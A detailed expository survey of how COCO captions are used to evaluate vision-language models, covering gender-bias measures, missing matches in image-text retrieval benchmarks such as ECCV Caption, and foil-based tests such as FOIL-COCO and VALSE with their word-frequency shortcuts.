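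Models can also add references to race or nationality that the human captions don't contain. Zhao and colleagues found that one of their six models used racial or cultural terms for 14 images, and for 10 of these no human captioner had done so. One of the model's captions mentioned a "mexican restaurant" in a picture of a farmers' market.

An error rate doesn't show which way a bias runs. A model might write "woman" too readily when it sees an umbrella, or "umbrella" too readily when it sees a woman. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, propose a measure called directional bias amplification in captioning (DBAC) to separate the two. Let $a$ be a gender and $t$ an object:

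$$\omega_{a\to t} = Q_a\,\frac{P(t)}{P(a)}, \qquad \omega_{t\to a} = Q_t\,\frac{P(a)}{P(t)}, \qquad \text{DBAC} = \frac{\omega_{\text{model}}-\omega_{\text{human}}}{\omega_{\text{model}}+\omega_{\text{human}}}.$$

$Q_a$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained to guess the gender from captions with the gendered words deleted. $Q_t$ is the accuracy of one that guesses the object from captions with the object words deleted. The fractions come from Bayes' theorem and are meant to turn these accuracies into rough estimates of how likely the object is given the gender, or the gender given the object. The denominator is the share of images with the given gender or object, so it is the same for human and model captions. The numerator is the share of captions that mention the other of the two. DBAC runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's captions are more biased than the human ones.

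Suppose half the images in a small collection contain an umbrella. Women appear in 30% of the human captions, and the classifier guesses the object correctly 60% of the time. For the model's captions, the figures are 36% and 70%. Then

$$\omega_{\text{human}} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.5} = 0.36, \quad \omega_{\text{model}} = \frac{0.7 \times 0.36}{0.5} = 0.504, \quad \text{DBAC}_{t\to a} = \frac{0.144}{0.864} \approx 0.17.$$

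The model has amplified the step from umbrella to woman.

Nair and colleagues tested 13 models, ten of them trained on COCO captions. Eight of those ten had positive scores from object to gender, up to 0.27. The three models not trained on COCO captions, including LLaVA, had slightly negative scores. From gender to object, all 13 models had negative scores, as low as −0.76. Nair and colleagues conclude that the models are fairer than people at naming objects given a gender.

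Some of the large negative scores may simply reflect how seldom the models name the objects. Suppose people name the umbrella in 40% of captions and a model names it in 10%, while the classifier predicts gender equally well from both sets. DBAC from gender to object is then $(0.1-0.4)/(0.1+0.4) = -0.6$, although the only difference is that the model mentions umbrellas less often.

Recent models make few gender errors on COCO. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, had six models caption 2,130 images, half of men and half of women. Each model's error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points. The study used only images of one person with a clear gender label and, like Burns and colleagues, didn't count neutral words as errors. The same models did far worse when they had to choose between "his" and "her" in sentences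 about people at work. MiniCPM-o 2.6 had a gap of 0.09 points on COCO, but in one version of the pronoun test its error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men. A small gap on COCO captions is therefore poor evidence that a model is unbiased in other tasks.

*BioPro* (2025) uses COCO to test whether models guess a person's gender. It counts how often a model uses a gendered word for the 3,410 images labeled "unsure", in which the person may be facing away, for example.

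### Measuring bias with pictures like these

Researchers also use gender-annotated photographs to test whether a model treats men and women differently. But the men and women in these photographs appear in different surroundings, and the model may be responding to those. For example, a model that ignores the person might answer "yes" to "Can this person work independently?" for 60% of outdoor pictures and 40% of indoor ones. If 70% of the men and 40% of the women are outdoors, it would answer "yes" for 54% of the men and 48% of the women. This six-point gap looks like gender bias but comes entirely from the surroundings.

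In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guess gender from one kind of information at a time in four collections: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They used sets with equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. For COCO-gender, accuracy was 76.3% from a list of the objects in the image, 60.9% from the background without the person, 56.3% from coarse patches of colour and 51.0% from lighting. The object lists can include clothes such as skirts, so the 76.3% doesn't come only from the surroundings.

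Next they altered the images. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness. A separate check confirmed that the changes didn't affect how people perceived gender. The researchers then asked text-generating models about personality, skills and suitable jobs, and measured the gap between men and women in the share of "yes" answers. The table shows how much the mildest version of each change moved this gap on COCO-gender, as a percentage of the gap's original size.

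| Model | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.7 | 1.1 | 31.1 | 165.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.2 | 0.7 | 19.6 | 8.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 1.2 | 2.1 | 29.5 | 175.4 |
| EAGLE-8B | 7.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 38.6 |

A shift of 175% means that the gap either grew to 2.75 times its size or changed sign. Changes to objects and backgrounds, which predict gender best, shifted the gap most. Results for CLIP and similar models shifted less. Hirota and colleagues measured the imbalance between the numbers of men and women in the images these models retrieved for prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". On COCO-gender, the mildest changes to objects and backgrounds shifted that score by 7–15%.

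The ranking of models changed as well. On FACET, Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap on the original images but the second largest after the researchers masked objects. Someone choosing the least biased model could therefore pick a different one because of a change unrelated to gender.

The percentages may exaggerate the effect. If a model says yes for men two percentage points more often than for women, a 100% change in that gap is only two points. Stronger changes to the images also didn't always have larger effects. Masking 30% of the objects moved mPLUG-Owl3's gap by 7%, less than masking 10% did. Some of the movement may therefore come from instability in the models' answers rather than from gendered surroundings. Either way, a single score from these images is a poor measure of how a model responds to gender itself.

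Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection free of such cues, because nobody can label and balance every colour and background, and image generators are biased too. They recommend publishing each bias score with its average shift $\Delta$ under such changes. In their example, a gap of 0.05 that shifts by 10% is more trustworthy than a gap of 0.03 that shifts by 50%. They also suggest a combined score, the gap multiplied by $1+\alpha\Delta$, where $\alpha$ sets how much stability counts. With $\alpha = 1$, though, the combined scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model gets the better score. The formula matches their judgement only if $\alpha$ is above 2.

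### When a skew distorts a grounding score

A skew in the corpus inflates a grounding score if it helps a model choose the right answer. For example, a model might have to choose between "A man rides a motorcycle" and "A woman rides a motorcycle" for each photo of a motorcyclist. If 80% of the riders are men, a model that always picks "man" scores 80% without using the photos. If the options are "A man rides a motorcycle" and "A man rides a horse", the skew toward men doesn't help, because both captions mention a man.

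In a study by Burns and colleagues, a Show and Tell model used the wrong gender in 12.8% of captions on images with the usual surplus of men, and in 19.3% on a set with 500 men and 500 women. The unbalanced images therefore understated the error rate by about a third. Even with equal totals, a model may still be able to guess gender from nearby objects, for example if most of the motorcycles appear with men and most of the umbrellas with women. Test builders have to balance the numbers of men and women within each object or setting, or report results separately for the unusual combinations.

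When the skew doesn't favour either answer, the score is sound for pictures like those in the test but may not hold for others. A model that can tell a dog from a cat in COCO's photographs has shown that skill mostly on pictures from North America and Europe. How much this matters depends on how much the appearance of objects varies between regions. In 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems on photographs of household items from 54 countries, and accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. Those systems are old, but a COCO score can't show whether newer models still have this gap.

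An average can also hide poor results for a small group. With nine images of lighter-skinned people for each image of a darker-skinned person, a model with 90% accuracy on the first group and 70% on the second averages 88%. Scoring the groups separately would reveal the difference, but a small group's score is imprecise. If a model answers one question about each of the 226 images of darker-skinned women and gets 80% right, the margin of error is about plus or minus five percentage points.

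## Captions that fit images they were not written for

The simplest way to make a test from COCO's captions is to separate them from their images and have a model match them up again. Researchers call this image-text retrieval and usually run it on the 5,000 test images of the Karpathy split, which have 25,010 captions according to *ELIP* (2025), a paper on image search. In text-to-image retrieval, the model gets one caption and ranks all 5,000 images by how well they fit it. In image-to-text retrieval, it gets one image and ranks all the captions. An answer counts as correct only if a worker wrote that caption for that image.

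The usual score is Recall@K, the percentage of queries with at least one correct answer among the model's first K results. K is normally 1, 5 or 10. Random ranking gives a Recall@1 of 0.02% for both image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval. Image-to-text scores tend to be higher because any of an image's five captions counts as correct.

Some papers instead divide the test images into five sets of 1,000 and average the results, which makes the task easier. *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that BLIP, a large model tuned on COCO captions, averaged 86.1% recall over the two directions with 1,000 images and 73.1% with 5,000. A COCO recall figure therefore means little unless the paper gives the number of images.

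### Right answers that count as wrong

Chun and colleagues show two COCO photographs of men playing tennis, along with seven captions such as "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet". All seven captions fit both photographs, but COCO pairs each caption with only one of them, so the other correct pair is a missing match. If a model is given the caption "A man on a court swinging a tennis racket" and ranks the photograph COCO doesn't pair with it first, its answer is right, but its Recall@1 for that query is zero.

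Many COCO captions fit images they were not written for because the dataset's makers repeatedly searched Flickr for the same objects, which produced many similar scenes. Captioners saw one image at a time, so they had no reason to distinguish one tennis player from another.

Finding every missing match by hand is impractical, since 5,000 images and 25,000 captions form 125 million pairs. *Crisscrossed Captions* (Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues, 2020) looked for likely matches indirectly. If two images had similar captions, people rated how similar the images were. If a computer model scored two images as similar, people rated how similar a caption of one was to a caption of the other. For the pairs rated most similar, the researchers combined the image from one side with the caption from the other. Five people rated each combination from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 3 counted as a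 match. This increased the number of matches by about 40% but raised the tested models' recall by only 1–3%.

*Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2021), an earlier paper led by Chun, used COCO's object labels instead of new human ratings. Each image has a list of 80 zeros and ones that records which object categories appear in it. Under the paper's rule, Plausible Match, a caption fits any image whose list differs from that of the caption's own image in at most $\zeta$ places, where $\zeta$ is 0, 1 or 2. Two photographs that show only a person and a tennis racket therefore share all their captions. But so do a photograph of a man walking a dog and one of a woman washing a dog, because the labels don't record what anyone is doing. *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations* (2022) also questions whether shared objects are enough to show a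 match, and uses the ratings from Crisscrossed Captions instead.

### How Chun and colleagues built ECCV Caption

ECCV Caption (Extended COCO Validation) uses models to propose matches between images and captions, and people to judge them. Chun and colleagues took 1,261 images and 1,333 captions from the test set as queries. For each query, five matching models (PVSE, VSRN, PCME, ViLT and CLIP) searched the full test set and each proposed its top five results, many of which overlapped.

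Mechanical Turk workers judged 43,200 pairs in batches of 20. Each batch included one known match and one known mismatch to catch careless work. Workers could answer "100% YES", "Partially YES", "Mostly NO" or "100% NO", and both kinds of yes counted as a match. The number of approved batches equals the number issued, so each pair seems to have been judged by one worker, compared with five in Crisscrossed Captions.

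The researchers also removed 32 faulty captions. Eighteen, such as "I am unable to see an image above," came from workers who had apparently seen no picture. Finally, they added the matches from Crisscrossed Captions. The resulting dataset averages 17.9 correct captions per image, about 3.6 times as many as COCO, and 8.5 correct images per caption, compared with one in COCO.

Before adding those earlier matches, Chun and colleagues used the workers' judgements to check the three older answer keys. Precision is the percentage of a key's matches that workers accepted, and recall is the percentage of the accepted matches that the key contains. For Plausible Match, $\zeta$ was 0.

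| Answer key | Precision, image-to-text | Recall, image-to-text | Precision, text-to-image | Recall, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original COCO pairs | 96.9 | 21.1 | 96.4 | 13.8 |
| Crisscrossed Captions | 95.5 | 23.0 | 93.2 | 16.1 |
| Plausible Match | 65.3 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 61.8 |

Crisscrossed Captions is nearly as precise as the original pairing but adds few of the missing matches. Plausible Match includes more than half of them, but over a third of its pairs are wrong. Neither is a good substitute for having people judge the pairs.

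The recall figures probably overstate how complete all three keys are, because they count only items that the five models proposed. Workers still accepted 61–69% of the items that a model had ranked fifth, so they would probably have accepted many ranked sixth or lower.

But a "match" in ECCV Caption can be partly false. In the sample question for workers, the caption describes one grey horse while the picture shows a grey horse and a white one, and the instructions call this almost a match. When workers said what was wrong with a caption, they most often named the number of things (25% of the errors) or their colour (20%). The accepted captions for one photograph of zebras include "Herd of five zebras grazing in a field" and "A zebra is standing outside on the grass by itself", which can't both be true. Such errors may not matter to someone searching a photo library, but they do matter when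 testing whether a model connects "five" to what the image shows.

Far fewer captions match under a stricter standard. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave each COCO image the caption of a similar image. For nine in ten of the new captions, the two images shared an object category. Two annotators could mark each caption as valid, wrong in a detail or wrong in content, and both judged an estimated 61% of the new captions wrong. Captions often don't fit similar images, so a near miss in retrieval isn't necessarily an unlabeled match.

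### Scoring more than the first result

Recall@1 depends only on whether the first result is correct. With several correct answers per query, a score can also reflect how many of them the model finds. Chun and colleagues recommend mAP@R, the mean average precision over the first $R$ results, where $R$ is the number of correct items for the query. For one query,

$$\text{AP@}R = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)\,\text{rel}(i).$$

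Here $\text{rel}(i)$ is 1 if the result at rank $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $P(i)$ is the share of correct results among the first $i$. The average over all queries is mAP@R.

Suppose four images fit a caption, and a model places two of them at ranks 1 and 3 and the others below rank 4. The score is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + 0 + \frac{2}{3} + 0\right) \approx 0.42.$$

A second model whose first result is wrong but whose next three are right scores 0.48. Recall@1 is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second, so which model is better depends on the measure.

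Chun and colleagues argue that people's preferences agree with mAP@R. They collected 3,200 choices between pairs of ranked lists and report that people preferred a list with only the first result wrong to one with only the first result right. However, the raw votes in the paper's appendix strongly favour a list whose first five results are all wrong. Some labels were probably switched, so the study is hard to rely on.

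### How the ranking of models changed

Chun and colleagues scored 25 models with both the old and the new measures. The table gives the scores for seven of them, averaged over the two directions, with all 5,000 images in the pool.

| Model | COCO Recall@1 | ECCV Caption Recall@1 | ECCV Caption mAP@R | Proposed candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 73.1 | 91.0 | 40.5 | No |
| VinVL | 66.4 | 87.8 | 40.8 | No |
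| VSE∞ (best version) | 59.0 | 86.4 | 42.4 | No |
| VSRN | 46.7 | 81.5 | 42.3 | Yes |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.4 | 72.2 | 28.0 | No |
| PCME (retrained) | 39.5 | 78.7 | 41.7 | Yes |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 40.3 | 67.1 | 26.8 | Yes |

BLIP leads PCME by 34 points on COCO Recall@1 but is slightly behind it on mAP@R. The researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation between Recall@1 on COCO with 1,000 images and mAP@R on ECCV Caption was 0.47, so the two measures order roughly a quarter of model pairs differently. Crisscrossed Captions, by contrast, ranked the models in the same order as COCO Recall@1, with a correlation of 1.00 when the pool had 5,000 images.

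Missing matches account for only part of the disagreement behind the 0.47 correlation. If the measure stays Recall@1 and only the answer key changes to ECCV Caption's, the correlation with the COCO ranking is 0.72. The rest of the disagreement comes from scoring more of the ranked list than the top result. A model can be very good at finding one excellent match but mediocre at finding all the acceptable ones, and which ability matters depends on the purpose of the test.

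### Whether the proposing models have an advantage

VSRN and PCME came second and third of the 25 models on mAP@R, and both had proposed candidates for the answer key. PCME also comes from an earlier paper by Chun. Workers confirmed the correct matches that these models proposed, but a correct match found only by other models may never have been checked and so would count as wrong.

Chun and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested it. They made smaller answer keys, each from only one model's proposals, and scored all five proposing models against each key. In text-to-image retrieval, the model that supplied a key's proposals always had the highest Recall@1 or tied for it. VSRN scored 80.1 with a key made from its own proposals and 47.2 with one made from CLIP's. Keys that combined several models' proposals gave scores closer to those from the full key, and the researchers concluded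 that using five models reduces the bias.

This test can't settle the question of bias for models outside the group. It measures bias against the full five-model key, so the result drops to zero at five models by definition. VSRN, PCME and PVSE learned matching from COCO captions alone, and they were the only proposers that ranked higher on mAP@R than on COCO recall. Chun and colleagues find it reassuring that the other two proposers did not gain, but the same pattern would be expected if the key favoured the kind of match that COCO-trained models find. Such a bias may partly explain CLIP's low scores.

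Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, pooled the top ten results of six models and had people or OpenAI's model o3 judge whether each result matched its query. They estimated that leaving the items only one model had found unjudged would lower the share of queries for which that model's first result counted as correct by 6 to 23 percentage points. ECCV Caption puts every current model at this disadvantage, because the models that proposed its candidate matches date from 2021 or earlier.

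### Recall scores in 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers still report plain COCO recall. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, calls it standard practice. *SigLIP 2* (2025) includes COCO retrieval in its main comparison of image-text models. Two papers from November 2026, *SPARC* and *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction*, also use recall, and *SPARC* states that each caption has one correct image.

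Models without special tuning for COCO now rank the original image first for about half of the captions. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Recall@1 of 49.4% for text-to-image and 66.8% for image-to-text from an intermediate version of its model. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) reports 44–59% for text-to-image from nine models, with an easier pool of 2,500 images. In 2022, BLIP, which was tuned on COCO, had reached 64.3% for text-to-image and 81.9% for image-to-text with the full 5,000 images.

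Some researchers use the extended answer keys as a second check. Vo and colleagues improved text-to-image retrieval by also comparing the query with each image's other captions. Recall@1 for their six main models rose by 4.9 to 12.0 points on COCO, and by 3.1 to 11.5 points with ECCV Caption's key. *TowerBridge* (2026) reports in an appendix that its method raised the ECCV Caption scores of all 21 CLIP models it tested. In both cases, the method still helped when the extra matches were counted, although the scores changed.

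Beňová and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether missing matches limit today's scores. They took 100 captions and 100 images from COCO's 2017 validation set, which also has 5,000 images. The table shows how often each model's first result was correct according to the original pairs and according to o3.

| Model | Text-to-image, original pairs | Text-to-image, o3 | Image-to-text, original pairs | Image-to-text, o3 |
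|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 42 | 63 | 57 | 74 |
| BLIP-2 (reduced version) | 22 | 40 | 39 | 67 |
| FLAVA | 58 | 68 | 49 | 66 |
| SigLIP 2 | 65 | 76 | 67 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tuned on COCO | 44 | 60 | 51 | 68 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 61 | 74 | 69 | 93 |

Qwen3-VL-Embed's image-to-text score is 31 points short of perfect under the original pairs, and it regains 24 of those points when o3 is the judge. Its plain recall in that direction is therefore now limited mainly by the answer key. In text-to-image retrieval, missing matches explain between 23% and 36% of each model's apparent errors, and most of the rest seem to be real. Using o3's judgements hardly changes the ranking of the six models in either direction, but it does change the gaps between them. Qwen3-VL-Embed leads SigLIP 2 by two points in image-to-text retrieval under the original pairs and by 15 under o3's judgements.

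These figures have margins of error of 5 to 10 points. An expert who checked 709 of the COCO pairs rejected 17% of those o3 had accepted, and o3 had missed about a third of those the expert accepted. Overall, o3 accepted about a fifth fewer pairs than the expert, so the true share of missing matches may be higher.

Missing matches don't set a fixed ceiling on recall, however. If every caption had 8.5 equally good images, even a perfect model would rank the original first only about 12% of the time. Current models do so about half the time, which suggests that most of the extra images fit the caption less well than the original. Some of the errors are clear failures of grounding. Vo and colleagues show cases where a model ranked an image of a sandwich with meat above one of the vegetable sandwich in the caption, or a desk with one monitor above a desk with the two described.

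Judging each new model's results directly would avoid the bias towards older proposers. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes using a multimodal language model as the judge for searches that contain a negation. o3 judged 6,554 COCO pairs for about $6, whereas Chun and colleagues estimated that extending their human checks to every test query would cost almost $60,000. But a judge that misses a third of the valid pairs would still count some correct results as errors, so researchers still need people to check a sample of its answers.

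## Captions with one element made false: FOIL-COCO and VALSE

A retrieval test counts a caption as wrong for an image if a worker wrote it for a different one, but sometimes the caption fits both. Benchmark builders can avoid this problem by using foils, which are true captions with a word or phrase changed to make them false. For a photograph of cyclists approaching a bird, for example, the foil might describe them approaching a dog.

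A good foil differs from the true caption only in the element under test. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017), Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues criticise an earlier set of altered COCO captions for changing too much. In one item, two elephants in a grass field became a herd of giraffes in a dirt field, so a model could reject the caption because of the animals, their number or the ground. A good foil must also be false of the image, and it should sound as natural as the original, so that nobody can tell the two apart without the image.

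Parcalabescu and colleagues call a foil valid if it differs minimally from the original caption, it is false, and independent judges agree that only the original fits the image. They test the method that produces the foils for naturalness, and distinguish two ways it can fail. Distributional bias is a difference in how often words occur in true and false captions. If "dog" occurs mostly in false ones, a model can learn to reject captions that contain it. Plausibility bias means the false captions are less likely as sentences, whatever the image shows. Few photographs show a man standing under a chair, so a reader can guess that a caption describing one is false. A model usually has to learn from examples of the benchmark's captions to exploit distributional bias, but any good language model can exploit plausibility bias without them.

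### The four steps behind FOIL-COCO

FOIL-COCO, a dataset by Shekhar and colleagues, contains 297,268 pairs of true captions and foils for 97,847 COCO images. A program generated all the foils in four steps, using the object labels for some decisions and the captions for others.

The program first paired nouns, using only the names of the object categories. A noun could replace any other in its family, such as animals or vehicles, so "bird" could become "dog" and "bicycle" could become "motorcycle". The researchers used 73 names, which gave 472 pairs, counting "bird" to "dog" and "dog" to "bird" separately.

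The second step used only the word pairs, which the researchers randomly divided within each family between the training set (256 pairs) and the test set (216). If "dog" often replaced "bird" in training, that replacement would never appear in the test, so a model could not rely on having learned it.

The third step used both captions and labels. The program replaced a noun only if more than one of the image's captioners had used it, because an object that several people mention is probably prominent. The replacement had to come from a category that workers hadn't labelled in the image. Since COCO's labels cover nearly every object in their 80 categories, this should make almost all the foils false. The training set came from the official training images and the test set from the validation images, and together they yielded 3.3 million candidates.

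In the fourth step, the researchers kept the candidates that were hardest to reject, about one in 11. They used Neuraltalk, a captioning model by Karpathy and Li that had learned from COCO's original captions. They estimated the probability of a caption $C$ for an image $I$, given the dataset $T$, as

$$P(C \mid I, T) = 1 - l(C, \mathcal{N}(I)),$$

where $l$ measures how far the caption is from what the network $\mathcal{N}$ predicts for the image. The candidate with the highest value became the foil.

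The method works only where captioners used the same words as the labels. In the car-park photograph, workers labelled cars and suitcases, but the captions mention a van, an SUV and luggage, so the program would find nothing to replace. About a fifth of COCO's 123,287 images with public captions have no foil in the dataset.

### The first results

Shekhar and colleagues set three tasks: classifying a caption as true or false, finding the wrong word in a foil, and replacing that word with the right one. They tested two models built to answer questions about images (LSTM + norm I and HieCoAtt) and one captioning model (IC-Wang). They also trained a blind baseline, given only the captions, and a simple model that combined image and text features. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the true-or-false task, where guessing gives 50%.

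| | Foils | True captions | All captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 94.52 | 91.24 | 92.89 |
| HieCoAtt | 36.38 | 91.89 | 64.14 |
| LSTM + norm I | 34.51 | 92.02 | 63.26 |
| Joined image and text features | 32.98 | 89.16 | 61.07 |
| Blind baseline | 25.04 | 86.20 | 55.62 |
| IC-Wang | 45.44 | 38.98 | 42.21 |

Even the best model accepted almost two-thirds of the foils. HieCoAtt identified the wrong word among a foil's nouns 38.79% of the time, compared with 23.25% for guessing. People who had spotted a foil found the word 97% of the time. In the correction task, models chose from about 70 nouns. IC-Wang chose correctly 22.16% of the time, and the question-answering models less than 5%.

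The human figures come from 984 captions, each judged by three native English speakers. All three judged 76.32% of the captions correctly. Some of the judgments counted as errors were due to mistakes in the original COCO captions. The speakers rejected one about a "drown and white dog", where the captioner had meant "brown", and another that called a bicycle a motorcycle.

All three people also accepted some of the foils. In a caption about blue and orange birds, the program had treated "orange" as the fruit and replaced it with "banana", which the people apparently read as a colour. Another foil put a cat next to an opened keyboard instead of an opened laptop, which is hard to call false because a laptop has a keyboard. Both replacements passed the label check because workers had labelled no banana and no separate keyboard, but a sentence can pass as true even when it names an absent object.

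Shekhar and colleagues concluded from the blind baseline that language bias in the dataset was minimal. They took the other scores as evidence that models failed to combine language and vision.

The paper's own breakdown by noun pair gave reason to doubt that LSTM + norm I was comparing captions with pictures. The model caught at least 95% of the foils in which "racket" had become "glove", "kite" or "skis". It caught none in which "bicycle" or "motorcycle" had become "airplane", and 0.35% of those in which "bus" had. An airplane looks very different from a bicycle, so a model that compared the caption with the picture should have found these foils fairly easy. The pattern makes more sense if the model relied on wording, since a caption about a tennis player swinging a glove is odd whatever the picture shows.

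### A cue that needed no image

A year later, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, trained a small neural network on FOIL-COCO's captions without the images. The network received each caption as a bag of words, which lists the words without their order. It classified 89.33% of the captions correctly, including 90.34% of the foils. Its overall accuracy was 25 points higher than that of the best model in the original study, which saw the images, and not far below that of people.

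The researchers then used a method called LIME to find which word had most influenced each decision. LIME changes the input slightly many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. In "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes", the most influential word was "ball", the foil word that the program had inserted. Across the test set, the foil word was the most influential in 96.56% of cases.

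An invented example shows how one word can give away the answer. Suppose 100 true captions each mention one animal, and the program makes one foil from each. In the training set, it swaps dogs and sheep for each other, and cats and horses for each other. In the test set, it swaps dogs with horses and cats with sheep.

| Word | True captions | Foils in training | Foils in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
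| dog | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| cat | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| sheep | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| horse | 5 | 45 | 45 |

In each set, "sheep" occurs in 50 captions, 45 of which are false. A classifier that rejects every caption with "sheep" or "horse" and accepts the rest gets 180 of 200 right, or 90%, in both the training and test sets, although the two share no pair. Separating the pairs prevents a model from memorising replacements, but it doesn't change the counts of single words. In FOIL-COCO, 70 of the 73 nouns serve as foils in training and 71 in the test, so at least 68 serve as foils in both.

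Choosing the hardest foils didn't solve the problem either. The captioning model rated one sentence at a time for one image, and nobody compared how often each noun appeared in true and in false captions. A sentence can be likely even if its noun is far more common in false captions than in true ones.

Shekhar and colleagues' 2017 blind baseline, an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word), had the same information and scored only 55.62%. Madhyastha and colleagues also trained a text-only LSTM, which reached 85.07%, so such a network can find the cue. The 2017 baseline accepted 86% of the true captions and 75% of the foils, so it had mostly learned to answer "true". Shekhar and colleagues' model with joined image and text features has the same weakness. It scored 61.07%, while Madhyastha and colleagues' equivalent scored 87.45%.

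The most likely explanation is that the original models were poorly trained, though neither study establishes this. The later study also used a version of the data with about a quarter fewer foils, which may have made some difference. Either way, a near-chance score from a blind baseline shows only that one model found no shortcut. A bag-of-words classifier takes little compute to train and makes a good second check, because it has little to learn except which words go with which answer.

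Madhyastha and colleagues also gave the bag-of-words classifier information from the images. Standard image features lowered its score slightly, to 88.42%. A count of the objects in each category, taken from COCO's own labels, raised it to 96.45%, above the human score. The program that generated the false captions had used those labels to choose the false nouns, so the classifier was partly recovering the program's rule. With counts from an object detector instead, it still reached 95.14%. A model can therefore do very well on FOIL-COCO by checking nouns against a list of objects, without relating the objects to each other.

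Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged the bias to Madhyastha's team and said they were working on a fix. They had also published foils that change verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, and Madhyastha's team couldn't detect the same bias in these foils.

### How VALSE makes its foils

VALSE is largely a response to these problems. Parcalabescu and colleagues wanted to test more than nouns and to use foils that a model couldn't detect from the text alone. Their benchmark covers six phenomena.

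| Phenomenon | Items | Example of a change | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 505 | "no animals" to "animals" | Visual7W questions and answers |
| Plurality | 851 | "some flowers" to "exactly one flower" | COCO captions |
| Counting | 2,459 | "four zebras" to "six zebras" | Visual7W questions and answers |
| Spatial relations | 535 | "on a table" to "underneath a table" | COCO captions |
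| Actions | 1,597 | a man shouts at a woman, or she at him | SWiG, which labels actions and who takes part |
| Coreference | 812 | "Are they in a zoo?" answered "yes" instead of "no" | VisDial dialogues about images |

All VALSE items except the action items use COCO images. The usual total of 6,795 items relies on the benchmark's overview, which lists 1,633 action items, but the two kinds of action item number 648 and 949, or 1,597 together. The correct total is probably 6,759. The coreference items also contain a caption, but the altered word is the answer to a question about the image.

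To limit distributional bias, Parcalabescu and colleagues tried to give captions and foils the same word frequencies. For each spatial-relation foil that changed one preposition to another, they looked for a second foil that made the opposite change. For one kind of action item, they swapped the participants, so the caption and the foil contain the same words.

Plurality foils needed more care because changing a plural to a singular wouldn't make a caption false. If a vase holds some flowers, it also holds a flower. Changing the phrase to "exactly one flower" would make the caption false, but if "exactly one" appeared only in foils, it would give them away. So the researchers edited the true captions too, adding "exactly one" or "a single" to singular nouns and "some" or "a number of" to plural ones. They then made foils by changing singulars to plurals and plurals to singulars. As a result,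 the true captions in these items are not quite what COCO's workers wrote.

To limit plausibility bias, VALSE used language models to propose the replacements. For spatial relations, it hid the preposition and used SpanBERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, to suggest phrases of one to three words. It kept only suggestions that occurred elsewhere in the captions. Another model scored the grammar of the plurality and spatial foils, and VALSE discarded those that scored below 0.8.

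The researchers then used an entailment model to check that the foils were false. Such a model takes two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose a caption says that a mother scolds her son. Replacing "scolds" with "talks to" would make a useless foil, because scolding him involves talking to him. "Encourages" contradicts the caption. "Camps with" neither follows from the caption nor contradicts it, so someone would have to look at the picture to know whether it was false. For plurality and spatial relations, the researchers kept only contradictions. They didn't use the filter for actions, because up to 97.1% of the foils it would have removed were good.

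Finally, three people judged every item. They saw the image and both sentences, with the differing words in bold, and chose whether the first, the second, both or neither described the image, or said they couldn't tell. An item stayed if at least two of the three chose only the true caption. Depending on the test, between 74% and 95% of items passed.

This check is much stronger than FOIL-COCO's, but an item can pass by majority vote and still be doubtful. All three judges agreed on only 321 (60%) of the 535 spatial items that passed. Spatial wording is often vague. For example, one foil differs from its caption only in placing a fruit stall outside a market instead of in it.

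### How well the word frequencies match

Parcalabescu and colleagues measured the remaining difference between captions and foils with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$JS = \sqrt{\frac{KL(f \parallel m) + KL(c \parallel m)}{2}}.$$

Here $f$ and $c$ are the relative frequencies of the altered words or phrases in foils and captions, and $m$ is their average. $KL$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the foils and captions have none of these words or phrases in common. The invented example with dogs and sheep gives 0.73.

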